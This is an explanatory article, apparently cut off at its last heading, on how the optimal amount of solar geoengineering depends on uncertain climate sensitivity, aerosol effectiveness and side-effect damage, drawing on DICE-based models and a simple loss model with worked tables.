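# Solar geoengineering under uncertainty: how the optimal amount depends on beliefs about climate sensitivity and effectiveness

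## Solar geoengineering, climate sensitivity and the models that weigh them

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. It is also called solar radiation management or solar radiation modification (SRM). Interest in it has grown because cuts in greenhouse gas emissions have been too slow. According to the Royal Society's briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025), the average surface temperature in 2015–2024 was about 1.24 °C above its pre-industrial level, and the United Nations Environment Programme expects warming to peak at about 3.1 °C this century under current policies.

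Most studies assume stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release a sulphur compound, usually sulphur dioxide, at a height of about 20 km, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Economists and climate scientists have built models to calculate how much injection would be best. The result depends on several uncertain quantities, especially how strongly the climate responds to a change in its energy balance and how well the injections would work.

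As of late 2026, nobody has tried solar geoengineering at a scale that could change the climate. Research activity and private investment have grown markedly (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026, *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*). Two British public programmes, worth £67 million together, are probably the largest national commitment. Governments have agreed on very little, and the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject but adopted neither (Lazard, 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment collection *Planetary Power*).

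### How the injections would cool

About 30% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth bounces back to space off clouds, particles, the air and the ground. Stratospheric aerosol injection would raise that share slightly. Sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere turns into sulphuric acid over about a month, and the acid condenses into droplets small enough to scatter sunlight well. These droplets stay up for a year or two, long enough for winds to spread them over a whole hemisphere, whereas rain and settling clear particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks.

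The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and by mid-1992 the global mean surface temperature had dropped by 0.3 to 0.5 °C. The eruption is the best evidence that adding sulphur to the stratosphere would cool the planet, and climate modellers can test their models against it. It is weaker evidence of how much cooling each tonne of gas would produce. Estimates of the gas released range from 10 to 18 million tonnes, and the cooling per tonne varies by a factor of three when the extremes of both ranges are combined.

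An eruption is also a single pulse. Pinatubo's droplets fell out within a few years, before the oceans had responded fully, so a programme that released as much sulphur dioxide every year would cool the planet by much more than 0.5 °C. In such a programme, fresh gas would join an existing haze and make the droplets grow, and larger droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner. Land cools faster than sea after an eruption, whereas decades of injection would give the sea time to catch up. For these reasons the Royal Society warns against inferring the effects of a sustained programme directly from the volcanic record. Studies with several climate models estimate that 1 °C of cooling would require 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, about half to all of what Pinatubo released.

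Solar geoengineering is attractive partly because it acts quickly. Global temperature could start to fall within months of the first injections, and would certainly respond within a couple of years. Emission cuts act far more slowly because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. About 40% of any pulse leaves within 20 years and a further 20% within a century, but a fifth is still there after a thousand years.

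The other attraction is low cost. Helwegen, Wieners and colleagues (2019), in *Complementing CO2 emission reduction by solar radiation management*, assume that lifting a million tonnes of gas to 20 km costs $7 billion, based on published estimates of $2–10 billion. At that price, 1 °C of cooling would cost about $55–110 billion a year, or around 0.1% of world output. The Royal Society cites lower figures of a few tens of billions. The logistics look harder to manage than the cost. One degree of cooling would take about 1,800 flights a day carrying 15 tonnes each, compared with about 650 daily take-offs at London's Heathrow airport, and no existing large aircraft can carry such a load into the stratosphere over the tropics. A cost that is low relative to the world economy also doesn't mean that anyone could do it. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata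 Institute, describes research that found rogue actors unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

Solar geoengineering does not remove carbon dioxide. The gas keeps accumulating as long as emissions continue, and the oceans keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic. The droplets offset part of the warming only while new injections replace them. If injections stopped suddenly, more than half of the offset warming would probably return within a decade.

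### Radiative forcing and climate sensitivity

To set a gas that traps heat against a haze that reflects sunlight, one needs a common unit. Radiative forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases add to it and reflecting particles subtract from it. Every doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration adds roughly the same amount, about 3.9 W/m², so a rise from a pre-industrial concentration $C_0$ to a concentration $C$ gives

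$$F = 3.9 \times \log_2(C/C_0).$$

The carbon dioxide concentration has risen from around 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 425 today, which makes its forcing about 2.3 W/m². Injections that reduced forcing by 1 W/m² would cancel a little under half of that.

Forcing is not yet warming. A planet with a positive forcing takes in more energy than it gives off, and it warms until the extra heat it radiates closes the gap. Climate sensitivity, $S$, is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in degrees Celsius. If the response is proportional, a constant forcing $F$ eventually produces a warming of

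$$T = S \times F/3.9.$$

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, equivalently define sensitivity as 3.9 divided by the size of a feedback parameter, which is the extra energy that the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. A planet that loses heat easily therefore has a low sensitivity. The full warming takes a long time to occur because the oceans warm slowly. In climate models, about half of it occurs within ten years and only about two-thirds within a hundred.

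$S$ multiplies cooling as well as warming. Removing 1 W/m² of forcing lowers the long-run temperature by about 0.5 °C if sensitivity is 2 °C, 0.8 °C if it is 3 °C and 1.3 °C if it is 5 °C. So a more sensitive climate warms more, but offsetting each degree takes less forcing.

The usual reference for the value of $S$ is the sixth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Its 2021 volume gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5–4 °C and a very likely range, meaning at least a 90% chance, of 2–5 °C. The 170-year thermometer record has not settled the value, partly because particles from ordinary air pollution mask an uncertain share of the greenhouse warming, about a quarter, and partly because the oceans warm slowly. In *Climate Sensitivity*, the climate blogger Dean Rovang compares two published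 runs of a single model on the same mid-range emissions path, one with a sensitivity of 3 °C and one with 4 °C. The runs differ by less than 0.01 °C in 2000, 0.18 °C in 2025 and 1.3 °C in 2300.

The most serious recent challenges to the IPCC's range come from satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the Sun and the energy going back out. The imbalance has grown faster since 2001 than most climate models can reproduce. Bimpiri and colleagues compared 30 models with the satellite record for 2001–2025. Thirteen matched the average imbalance, and the relation between imbalance and sensitivity across the models suggests that those with sensitivities of 3–5 °C do best. Only ten matched the upward trend. This is stronger evidence against the bottom of the IPCC's range than against its middle.

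Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, go further, but they estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. The IPCC's very likely range for it is 1.2–2.4 °C, and theirs is 1.9–2.6 °C. They argue that earlier estimates from the temperature record were too low because natural variability, including an unusually cool eastern Pacific, held surface warming down in recent decades. However, other analyses that include the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 still arrive at about 1.8 °C, the IPCC's central value. An equilibrium climate sensitivity near 2 °C looks less plausible than it did in 2021. Three degrees remains a defensible best guess, though recent evidence gives some support for 3.5 °C.

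### Integrated assessment models and DICE

An integrated assessment model combines a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate to estimate which policy leaves people best off over the long run. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992 and later revised several times. Several of the main papers on the optimal amount of solar geoengineering add the technology to DICE.

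The model runs in a loop. The world economy produces output $Y$, production emits carbon dioxide, the gas adds forcing, forcing raises the temperature $T$, and warming destroys part of the output. Emission cuts weaken the loop but cost money. What remains to spend is, in simplified form,

$$Y_{\text{net}} = \frac{1 - A(\mu)}{1 + D(T)}\,Y, \qquad D(T) = \psi T^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the fraction of emissions avoided and $A(\mu)$ is the cost of avoiding them as a share of output. That cost climbs faster than $\mu$ does, because the cheapest cuts come first. The square in the damage term means that the third degree of warming hurts more than the second. The coefficient $\psi$ sets how much it hurts, and it is among the most disputed numbers in climate economics.

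In the model, a single imaginary planner decides for the whole world how much to consume, invest and cut emissions in each period. The planner chooses the path with the highest total welfare over all the generations in the model, but discounts the future. Later gains and losses count for less than present ones, partly because of impatience and partly because people in a growing economy will be richer, so a dollar will mean less to them. The discount rate matters greatly when damage arrives slowly. At 2% a year, $100 of harm a century from now counts for about $14 today, and at 4% it counts for about $2.

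The planner's solution also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the total discounted future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. On the best path, this equals the cost of avoiding one more tonne, because otherwise the planner could do better by cutting emissions more or less. A government could bring about the same path with a carbon tax at that level. Solar geoengineering lowers the social cost of carbon, because an extra tonne does less damage when reflecting particles offset part of the warming.

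Helwegen and colleagues show what it takes to put the technology in. Their planner chooses a rate of sulphur injection $I$ alongside the emission cuts, pays for the flights, and faces a damage term with four parts instead of one:

$$D = \psi_T T^2 + \psi_P P^2 + \psi_C C^2 + \psi_S I^2.$$

Here $P$ is the change in global rainfall, $C$ is the extra carbon dioxide in the air (a stand-in for ocean acidification) and $I$ is the injected sulphur. Helwegen and colleagues set the coefficients so that, at 2.5 °C of warming with no injections, temperature accounts for 60% of the damage, rainfall for 30% and carbon dioxide for 10%. The sulphur needed to cancel that warming would cause new damage equal to 20% of the original total. Injections can therefore reduce the temperature damage, but they change the rainfall damage in a complicated way, leave the carbon dioxide damage unchanged and add a new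 damage that grows with the square of the dose. They concede that the split is somewhat arbitrary and that almost no data exist on the economic harm from injections, but report that their main conclusions hold under other choices.

They also acknowledge the faults of DICE. It uses one crude damage function for the whole world, leaves out slow or irreversible harm, and has a very simple energy sector. It also assumes a single planner, which is perhaps the most awkward simplification for solar geoengineering, because in reality one country might act in its own interest and greatly affect its neighbours' weather. But DICE is simple enough that one can change a single assumption and see why the best policy changes.

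### What "effectiveness" means

The "effectiveness" of solar geoengineering can mean any of three quantities, and a model needs a separate value for each.

Forcing efficiency is how much forcing a million tonnes of injected sulphur per year removes. (Papers are often confused with one another because some count sulphur and others sulphur dioxide, which weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it.) In the relation that Helwegen and colleagues use, 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year removes 2 W/m², but removing 8.5 W/m² takes 100 million tonnes, because the droplets grow larger as more sulphur is injected. Climate models disagree about these figures by a factor of two or more. Outdoor experiments might reduce this disagreement. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, a research plan for stratospheric aerosol injection, estimates that small experiments would reduce uncertainty about the cooling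 by about 25%, and a later phase that tracks how the particles spread around the globe by about 66%.

Pattern match is how closely the regional changes from solar geoengineering undo the regional changes from greenhouse gases. Solar geoengineering cannot restore the old climate everywhere, partly because it and greenhouse gases affect rainfall differently. Warming increases global rainfall by about 2.5% per degree, while carbon dioxide also suppresses rainfall directly by making the atmosphere more stable. If injections cancelled all of the warming, they would cancel the increase but only a little of the suppression, leaving the world drier than before greenhouse gases rose. The effects also vary by region. Injection at the equator alone would sharply reduce rain there, whereas injection at about 30° north and south cools more evenly. Lazard notes that climate models differ on whether rainfall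 would rise or fall in some regions.

Side-effect damage is the harm that the injections themselves cause, such as ozone loss or damage to health, measured as a share of world output. It depends on the tonnes injected, not on how much cooling they achieve.

If forcing efficiency turns out to be low, a planner can compensate by injecting more sulphur, though this requires more flights and causes more side effects. More sulphur cannot correct a poor pattern match, because a larger dose of badly matched cooling also enlarges the mismatch. A model that uses a single "effectiveness" parameter for both forcing efficiency and pattern match will give misleading results about at least one of them.

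### Beliefs, and the question they raise

A modeller's belief about an unknown quantity is a probability distribution over its possible values. The mean is the best guess, and the spread is the width of the range around that guess. The IPCC's figures for climate sensitivity, a best estimate of 3 °C and a range of 2 to 5 °C, come close to specifying such a distribution. The range extends further above 3 °C than below it, so a distribution that fits these figures tends to have a longer tail on the high side and a mean slightly above its most probable value.

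A much cruder belief would give even odds that sensitivity is 2 °C or 4 °C, with a mean of 3 °C. New evidence might shift this to even odds on 3 °C or 5 °C, which raises the mean to 4 °C and leaves the spread unchanged. Or a modeller might decide that scientists have been overconfident and move to even odds on 1 °C or 5 °C, which widens the spread but keeps the mean at 3 °C. A third possibility is that the original odds stay the same but the planner learns which value is true before deployment, and so acts on 2 °C or 4 °C rather than on the average. Papers on solar geoengineering often call all three cases "uncertainty", but a result about one need not hold for another.

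The "amount" of solar geoengineering here means the share of forcing offset, which is the fraction of greenhouse forcing that it cancels. This is a cleaner measure than tonnes of sulphur, because the same tonnage has different effects in different climate models. If greenhouse gases add 4 W/m² and the droplets take away 1 W/m², the share is a quarter. A share of zero means no deployment, and a share of one means that no net forcing remains. The question is how the share a planner would choose changes with the planner's beliefs about climate sensitivity, forcing efficiency, pattern match and side-effect damage.

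## The optimal amount when every quantity is known

Solar geoengineering has an optimal amount because, as the dose rises, each increase brings less benefit while the harm grows. This is easiest to see when the planner knows exactly the greenhouse forcing, the climate's response to it, and the harm from warming and injections. A model simple enough to solve by hand then shows what determines the share of forcing to offset.

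### A one-line model

Let $R$ be the greenhouse forcing and $G$ the forcing that reflecting particles remove, both in W/m². Each W/m² of net forcing eventually warms the planet by $s$ degrees, so the remaining warming is $s(R-G)$. Suppose that warming damage grows with the square of the warming, as in DICE, and that side-effect damage grows with the square of the forcing offset. The total loss, as a share of world output, is

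$$L = a\,s^2(R-G)^2 + b\,G^2,$$

where $a$ is the damage per squared degree of warming and $b$ the side-effect damage per squared W/m² of offset. The model leaves out the cost of the flights, changes in rainfall, ocean acidification and the passage of time.

Offsetting a little more forcing saves warming damage at the rate $2as^2(R-G)$ and adds side-effect damage at the rate $2bG$. The planner should continue until the two are equal, which gives

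$$\frac{G}{R} = \frac{a\,s^2}{a\,s^2 + b}.$$

This share is zero only if warming does no harm, and one only if injections do no harm. The first bit of cooling removes the most damaging part of the warming and has almost no side effects. The last bit removes warming that does hardly any damage, and side effects are growing fastest by then. The share does not depend on $R$, so it would be the same in a world with twice the greenhouse forcing.

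If side-effect damage rose linearly with the amount of offset instead of with its square, the first W/m² would do as much harm as the last. The best share would then be exactly zero whenever full offsetting did at least twice the harm of unchecked warming.

The numerical example here uses $R = 5$ W/m², roughly what carbon dioxide alone would add at 680 parts per million. Rounding the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide up to 4 W/m² makes $s$ a quarter of climate sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 3 °C gives 3.75 °C of warming without injections. Setting $a \approx 0.0021$ makes this warming cost 3% of output, and setting $b = 0.0012$ makes offsetting all 5 W/m² also cost 3%. At a sensitivity of 3 °C, $as^2$ then equals $b$, so the best share is one half.

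| Case | Best share offset | Warming without injections | Warming left | Loss without injections | Loss at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2.5 °C | 41% | 3.1 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity 3 °C | 50% | 3.75 °C | 1.9 °C | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity 5 °C | 74% | 6.25 °C | 1.7 °C | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Sensitivity 3 °C, a tenth of the side-effect damage | 91% | 3.75 °C | 0.3 °C | 3.0% | 0.3% |
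| Sensitivity 3 °C, ten times the side-effect damage | 9% | 3.75 °C | 3.4 °C | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Climate sensitivity changes the best dose much more than the best temperature. Across the three sensitivities, the planner ends up with between 1.7 and 1.9 °C of warming, because in a more sensitive climate each W/m² of cooling is more valuable and also lowers the temperature more. The temperature stays this steady only while the damage from unchecked warming and the damage from full offsetting are of similar size. Side-effect damage changes both the dose and the temperature. The planner cancels almost all the warming if this damage is a tenth as large, and accepts almost all of it if the damage is ten times as large.

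### The same half in a larger model

*Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (Belaia, 2019) puts a similar trade-off into the 2016 version of DICE. The planner can cut emissions, remove carbon dioxide from the air, and use solar geoengineering. Carbon removal lies on the same cost curve as emission cuts, past the point where net emissions reach zero. In the model, solar geoengineering costs nothing to deploy, but the damage from its side effects grows with the square of the forcing it offsets.

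Belaia borrowed a rule for the size of that damage from the economist Juan Moreno-Cruz and the physicist David Keith. Under the rule, cancelling the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide does as much harm as the warming from that doubling would have done, which is 2.2% of world output. When the planner can use only emission cuts and solar geoengineering, injections begin at once and offset about half of the greenhouse forcing throughout the simulation. The temperature settles at about 3 °C above its 1900 level, compared with 4 °C under emission cuts alone.

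The one-line model gives a best share of one half whenever the side-effect damage equals the temperature damage, so Belaia's half mostly follows from assuming that they are equal. Belaia says that no real evidence exists to set the side-effect damage, and deliberately chose a large value, although the studies available at the time suggested that side effects were rather small. Helwegen and colleagues put the side-effect damage at about a third of the temperature damage, which gives a best share of 75% in the one-line model.

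The larger model adds timing. With all three instruments available, injections start alongside emission cuts and peak at about 2 W/m² in 2143, around when net emissions reach zero. They then decline as carbon removal lowers the CO₂ concentration. Solar geoengineering therefore comes before net carbon removal in the model, whereas Belaia expected most people in climate policy to rank it last and to assume that it would also come last in time.

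Belaia also varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Change in assumption | Peak forcing offset (W/m²) | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Twice the climate damage | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Twice the side-effect damage | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| A tenth of the side-effect damage | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Side-effect damage rises in a straight line | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The discount rate hardly matters to the peak, which rises only from 1.8 to 2.0 W/m² when the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare goes from zero to 3% a year. Side-effect damage matters most because it also affects emissions. With a tenth of the side-effect damage, Belaia's planner emits 8.7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total instead of 4.0 trillion, so there is far more forcing to offset. The one-line model cannot capture this because it holds $R$ fixed.

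### A formula for the best injection rate

Only a computer can solve DICE, which makes it hard to trace a result back to a particular input. Meier and Traeger (2022), in *SolACE*, built an integrated assessment model whose best injection rate follows from a formula. They express the joint effect of carbon dioxide and sulphur as a single number, the carbon dioxide concentration that would produce the same forcing on its own, measured relative to the pre-industrial level:

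$$m_{\text{eq}} = f_0 + f_1 m + f_2 I - f_3\, m^{n} I^{1-n}.$$

Here $m$ is the actual concentration relative to the pre-industrial level (about 1.5 today) and $I$ is the injection rate in million tonnes of sulphur a year. The last term is the cooling. Because $1-n$ is less than one, each extra tonne cools less than the one before.

In this model, the damage from warming is proportional to $m_{\text{eq}}$. That comes from a deliberate choice of functions: forcing rises with the logarithm of the concentration, damage rises exponentially with temperature, and the two cancel out. If each unit of $m_{\text{eq}}$ costs $\gamma$ and each million tonnes of sulphur costs $d$, the planner should inject until the cooling from one more tonne is worth no more than the harm it does:

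$$(1-n)\,\gamma f_3\left(\frac{m}{I}\right)^{n} = d + \gamma f_2.$$

Solving for $I$ gives the best rate,

$$I^* = \left(\frac{(1-n)\,\gamma f_3}{d + \gamma f_2}\right)^{1/n} m.$$

The symbols have these meanings, with the values that Meier and Traeger fitted or that they used in a follow-up paper, Meier and Traeger (2023), *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*:

- $\gamma$ is the climate damage, about 1.7% of output. It is the product of a discount factor for the model's ten-year step (0.87), the share of output lost at 3 °C of warming (3.2%), and a multiplier of 0.63 for how long added heat lingers in the air and oceans.
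- $f_3$ is the cooling strength of sulphur, 0.46.
- $n$ measures how fast the cooling per tonne fades as the dose rises. It is 0.69.
- $f_2$ is a small correction to the cooling, 0.014.
- $d$ is the share of world output lost for each million tonnes of sulphur injected in a year. It covers side effects and the cost of the flights, and the best guess is 0.1%.

The optimal injection therefore rises in exact proportion to the carbon dioxide concentration. It also increases with cooling strength and climate damage, and falls as side-effect damage rises. Because the exponent $1/n$ is about 1.45, doubling the whole denominator cuts the optimal injection by nearly two-thirds.

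In Meier and Traeger's scenario for 2050, carbon dioxide reaches 1.8 times its pre-industrial level, or about 500 parts per million. At that level, the formula gives an optimal amount of about 5 million tonnes of sulphur a year. In the climate-model results to which they fitted the cooling term, this amount removes 1.64 W/m², about half of the 3.3 W/m² that the extra carbon dioxide adds. If warming does twice as much damage, the optimal amount roughly doubles, to 10 million tonnes.

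The formula's fit covers injections of 2 to 50 million tonnes a year and concentrations from 1.5 to 3 times the pre-industrial level, and it assumes that some positive forcing remains. The formula has no parameter for climate sensitivity, which the calibration fixes at 3 °C. A more sensitive climate would have to be represented by a larger climate damage, so the formula is better suited to questions about side effects than about sensitivity.

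### How little anyone knows about side-effect damage

The cost of the flights is a very small part of $d$. Meier and Traeger averaged published cost estimates and got $2.3 billion per million tonnes of sulphur, or 0.0017% of world output. The best guess for $d$ is 0.1% of output, or about $135 billion, so nearly all of it represents harm that nobody has measured.

Meier and Traeger converted three published guesses into this unit: one from Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni; one from Marlos Goes, Nancy Tuana and Klaus Keller; and one from Garth Heutel, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Soheil Shayegh. The last column below gives the formula's result at 500 parts per million, using the values listed above.

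| Guess | Original assumption | Output lost per million tonnes of sulphur | Best injection (million tonnes of sulphur a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes, Tuana and Keller, low end | No loss | 0 | Enough to cancel all the forcing |
| Emmerling and Tavoni | 3% of consumption for each 3.5 W/m² offset | 0.1% | 4.8 |
| Goes, Tuana and Keller, high end | 5% of output for offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide | 0.17% | 2.5 |
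| Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh | 3% of output for returning forcing to its pre-industrial level | 0.21% | 1.9 |

The original estimates are round numbers, and their agreement on a few per cent of output is weak evidence because none of them is based on observed harm. Converting them to a figure per tonne adds more uncertainty. To convert Emmerling and Tavoni's 3%, Meier and Traeger had to decide how much sulphur offsets 3.5 W/m². Their own cooling curve gives 25 million tonnes at one carbon dioxide concentration and more than 40 million at a higher one. They chose 30 million. The low and high amounts would have given 0.12% and less than 0.075% per million tonnes.

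The spread is narrower when measured as a share of forcing offset than in tonnes, because small doses cool more per tonne. In the same climate-model results, 2 million tonnes offsets 1.11 W/m², a third of the forcing at 500 parts per million. The published guesses therefore imply that the best share is between a third and all of the forcing. A later version of *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences* (Meier and Traeger, 2026) still describes models with known values as highly sensitive to the assumed damage from solar geoengineering.

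### When aerosols fail a cost-benefit test, and when they pass

The first question is whether to inject at all. In 2011 Goes, Tuana and Keller concluded that replacing emission cuts with aerosols would fail a cost-benefit test under most of the assumptions they tried. Bickel and Agrawal (2012), in *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering*, rebuilt their model and closely reproduced the result, then reversed it by changing the options the planner could choose from.

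Goes, Tuana and Keller started from the 2007 version of DICE. They gave more weight to the distant future, used a climate module that responds faster to aerosols, and made damage depend on both the amount and the speed of warming. They assumed that damage from side effects rises linearly with the amount of forcing offset. They averaged welfare over 6,300 combinations of climate sensitivity, climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

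They then offered the planner two policies. One was an optimal programme of emission cuts starting in 2015, with a 25% reduction at once and 40% by 2025. The other had no emission cuts at all, and aerosols cancelled the whole greenhouse forcing. The aerosol programme would either run forever or stop for good after 50 years, with probability $p$. The planner is indifferent between the two policies when $p$ equals

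$$p^* = \frac{U_{\text{continuous}} - U_{\text{cuts}}}{U_{\text{continuous}} - U_{\text{stopped}}},$$

where each $U$ is the average welfare under that outcome. The numerator is the gain from a programme that never stops, compared with cutting emissions. The denominator is what a stop would cost.

In Bickel and Agrawal's reconstruction, aerosols fail if the chance of a stop is above about 15%, even with no side effects. They also fail if offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide costs more than 0.74% of output, even if they are certain to continue. Goes, Tuana and Keller had put this second threshold at about 0.60%. By the conversion Meier and Traeger used, 0.74% is only about 0.025% per million tonnes of sulphur, a quarter of their best guess. The tolerance for a stop is low mainly because the hidden warming returns quickly afterwards. Total damage in the central case briefly exceeds 6% of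 output, and the temperature catches up with the no-policy path within about 40 years.

Bickel and Agrawal objected that this choice loads the cost of abandoning emission cuts onto aerosols. They changed the terms one at a time:

- If society can start cutting emissions once the aerosols stop, aerosols without side effects pass up to an 89% chance of a stop, instead of 15%. Bickel and Agrawal simply moved the original emission cuts to 2065 without optimizing them, so the true threshold would be higher.
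- If a war or a broken treaty could end the emission cuts as well as the aerosols, aerosols pass at any probability as long as the side-effect damage stays below 0.11%.
- If the alternative is no climate policy at all, aerosols pass over almost the whole range.
- If the planner keeps emission cuts, though weaker ones, and adds 1 W/m² of aerosol cooling, the combination passes even when a stop is certain, provided that the side-effect damage is below 0.7%.

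They also tried the standard DICE discount rate, which gives less weight to the distant future. With that rate, even the original all-or-nothing choice passes the cost-benefit test when aerosol use is certain to stop, as long as side-effect damage is below 0.5%. This is the least persuasive of their changes, because it favors aerosols partly by discounting the harm done to people alive after 2065 more heavily.

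The first and last changes in the list are more convincing. A society that loses its aerosols would be unlikely to refuse to cut emissions, and nobody needs to choose between the two policies. But the reversal has been shown only for fairly mild side effects. Bickel and Agrawal tested damages of up to 2% of output from offsetting a doubling of CO2, while Belaia's default is 2.2% and Emmerling and Tavoni's guess is 3% for a similar amount of cooling. Bickel and Agrawal also say that they did not look for the best amount of aerosols.

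Comparing only full offsetting with none can hide the value of the technology. At the central values of the one-line model, offsetting all the forcing costs 3% of output, exactly as much as offsetting none, but offsetting half would save 1.5% of output every year. Goes, Tuana and Keller also briefly examined a mixture of aerosols and emission cuts, without the risk that the aerosols would stop. The best amount of aerosols then fell to zero only when offsetting a doubling of CO2 cost more than 5% of output.

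## How uncertainty about a quantity changes the optimal amount

In the one-line model, the planner knew how much the climate warms per unit of forcing and how much harm the injections do. A real planner would have only beliefs about these quantities and would have to choose a dose before learning the true values. The usual rule in economics is to choose the dose with the lowest average loss, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

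### The one-line model with beliefs

The model also needs a way to represent injections that cool more or less than planned. Let $e$ be the cooling delivered per unit planned. A planner who orders an offset of $G$ W/m² gets $eG$, so $e = 0.5$ means that the injections remove half as much forcing as expected. The warming left is $s(R-eG)$. Side-effect damage still depends on $G$, which sets the tonnes injected. The loss becomes

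$$L = a\,s^2(R-eG)^2 + b\,G^2.$$

Suppose that the beliefs about $s$, $e$ and $b$ are independent, meaning that learning one of them would tell the planner nothing about the other two. Writing $E$ for the average over the belief, the average loss is

$$E[L] = a\,E[s^2]\left(R^2 - 2R\,E[e]\,G + E[e^2]\,G^2\right) + E[b]\,G^2.$$

The planner should raise $G$ until the average gain from a little more cooling equals the average extra harm:

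$$a\,E[s^2]\left(R\,E[e] - E[e^2]\,G\right) = E[b]\,G.$$

Solving for the share gives

$$\frac{G}{R} = \frac{a\,E[s^2]\,E[e]}{a\,E[s^2]\,E[e^2] + E[b]}.$$

If the planner knows all three values and $e = 1$, this reduces to the earlier formula. In general, the optimal amount depends on the average of squared sensitivity, $E[s^2]$, and the plain average of side-effect damage, $E[b]$. The average of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so a wider spread around the same mean raises $E[s^2]$ and $E[e^2]$ but does not change $E[b]$.

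The table applies the formula to several beliefs, using the values that gave a best share of 50% when the planner knew everything. Its last column shows what the planner would choose after learning the truth.

| Belief | Best share, chosen before the truth is known | Best share once the truth is known |
|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity 2.5 °C (80% chance) or 5 °C (20%) | 53% | 41% or 74% |
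| Sensitivity 2 °C or 4 °C, even odds | 53% | 31% or 64% |
| Sensitivity 1 °C or 5 °C, even odds | 59% | 10% or 74% |
| Sensitivity 3 °C or 5 °C, even odds | 65% | 50% or 74% |
| Cooling delivered half or one and a half times the plan, even odds | 44% | 40% or 46% |
| Side-effect damage zero or twice the best guess, even odds | 50% | 100% or 33% |

### Why a wider range pushes in different directions

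The belief in the second row has a mean sensitivity of 3 °C, the same as the baseline. Under this belief, unchecked warming would cost 3.3% of output on average, compared with 3.0% when sensitivity is known to be 3 °C. Injections could therefore prevent more damage on average, while their side effects are no worse, so the optimal amount rises from 50% to 53%. Without side effects, the optimal amount would not depend on sensitivity.

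Uncertainty about the cooling delivered has the opposite effect. When $e$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, $E[e^2]$ is 1.25 and the best share falls to 44%. With the even odds in the table, a planner who tried to cancel all 5 W/m² would end up with either 2.5 W/m² of warming forcing or 2.5 W/m² of cooling forcing, which the model counts as equally harmful. Each extra unit of planned offset widens the gap between the two outcomes, so the planner offsets somewhat less.

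Economists know this as Brainard's principle. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who is unsure how strongly an instrument acts. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, restates the model in terms of a central bank. The bank wants to keep some variable, such as inflation's distance from its target, at zero. A shock $x$ has pushed the variable away, and each unit of the instrument $r$ pulls it back by $k$ on average, with variance $\sigma_k^2$. If the loss is the square of the miss, the best response is

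$$r = \frac{k\,x}{k^2 + \sigma_k^2}.$$

If the bank were sure of $k$, it would set $r = x/k$ and undo the shock completely. When it is unsure, it responds less and misses the target on average, because a stronger response would make the outcome more volatile. The solar geoengineering formula reduces to the bank's formula when side effects are zero. The best share is then $E[e]/E[e^2]$, or 80% in the example, whereas a planner sure of the cooling would offset everything.

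Brainard also found that uncertainty about anything that adds to the outcome, without multiplying the instrument, does not change the best response. In this model, that applies to uncertainty about natural swings in temperature and about the greenhouse forcing $R$, for example because air pollution masks an unknown part of it. The best dose depends on $R$ only through its average.

Uncertainty does not always call for caution. Barlevy points to later work in which a policymaker facing uncertainty should respond more aggressively than one who knows everything. Climate sensitivity is an example. It multiplies the effect of the injections, much as $e$ does, but it also multiplies the warming from greenhouse gases, so the injections cool more when there is more warming to offset.

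The result for sensitivity also depends on the assumption that beliefs about sensitivity and effectiveness are independent. Suppose scientists had learned from volcanic eruptions exactly how many degrees of cooling a planned W/m² would bring, but not whether this came from an effective haze or from a sensitive climate. A high $s$ would then always go with a low $e$, and the planner would know their product. Uncertainty about sensitivity would affect only the warming from greenhouse gases, so it would be additive, and the best share would return to 50%. The volcanic record is much less precise than that, but it does link the two quantities to some extent, so 53% is probably slightly too high.

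In this model, uncertainty about side-effect damage does not change the optimal amount of geoengineering. At every dose, a 50% chance of no harm and a 50% chance of twice the expected harm give the same average loss as the expected harm for certain. This result assumes a planner who cares only about average output, and it no longer holds if the planner is averse to risk or can learn the damage before choosing the dose.

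### Width, best guess and discovery

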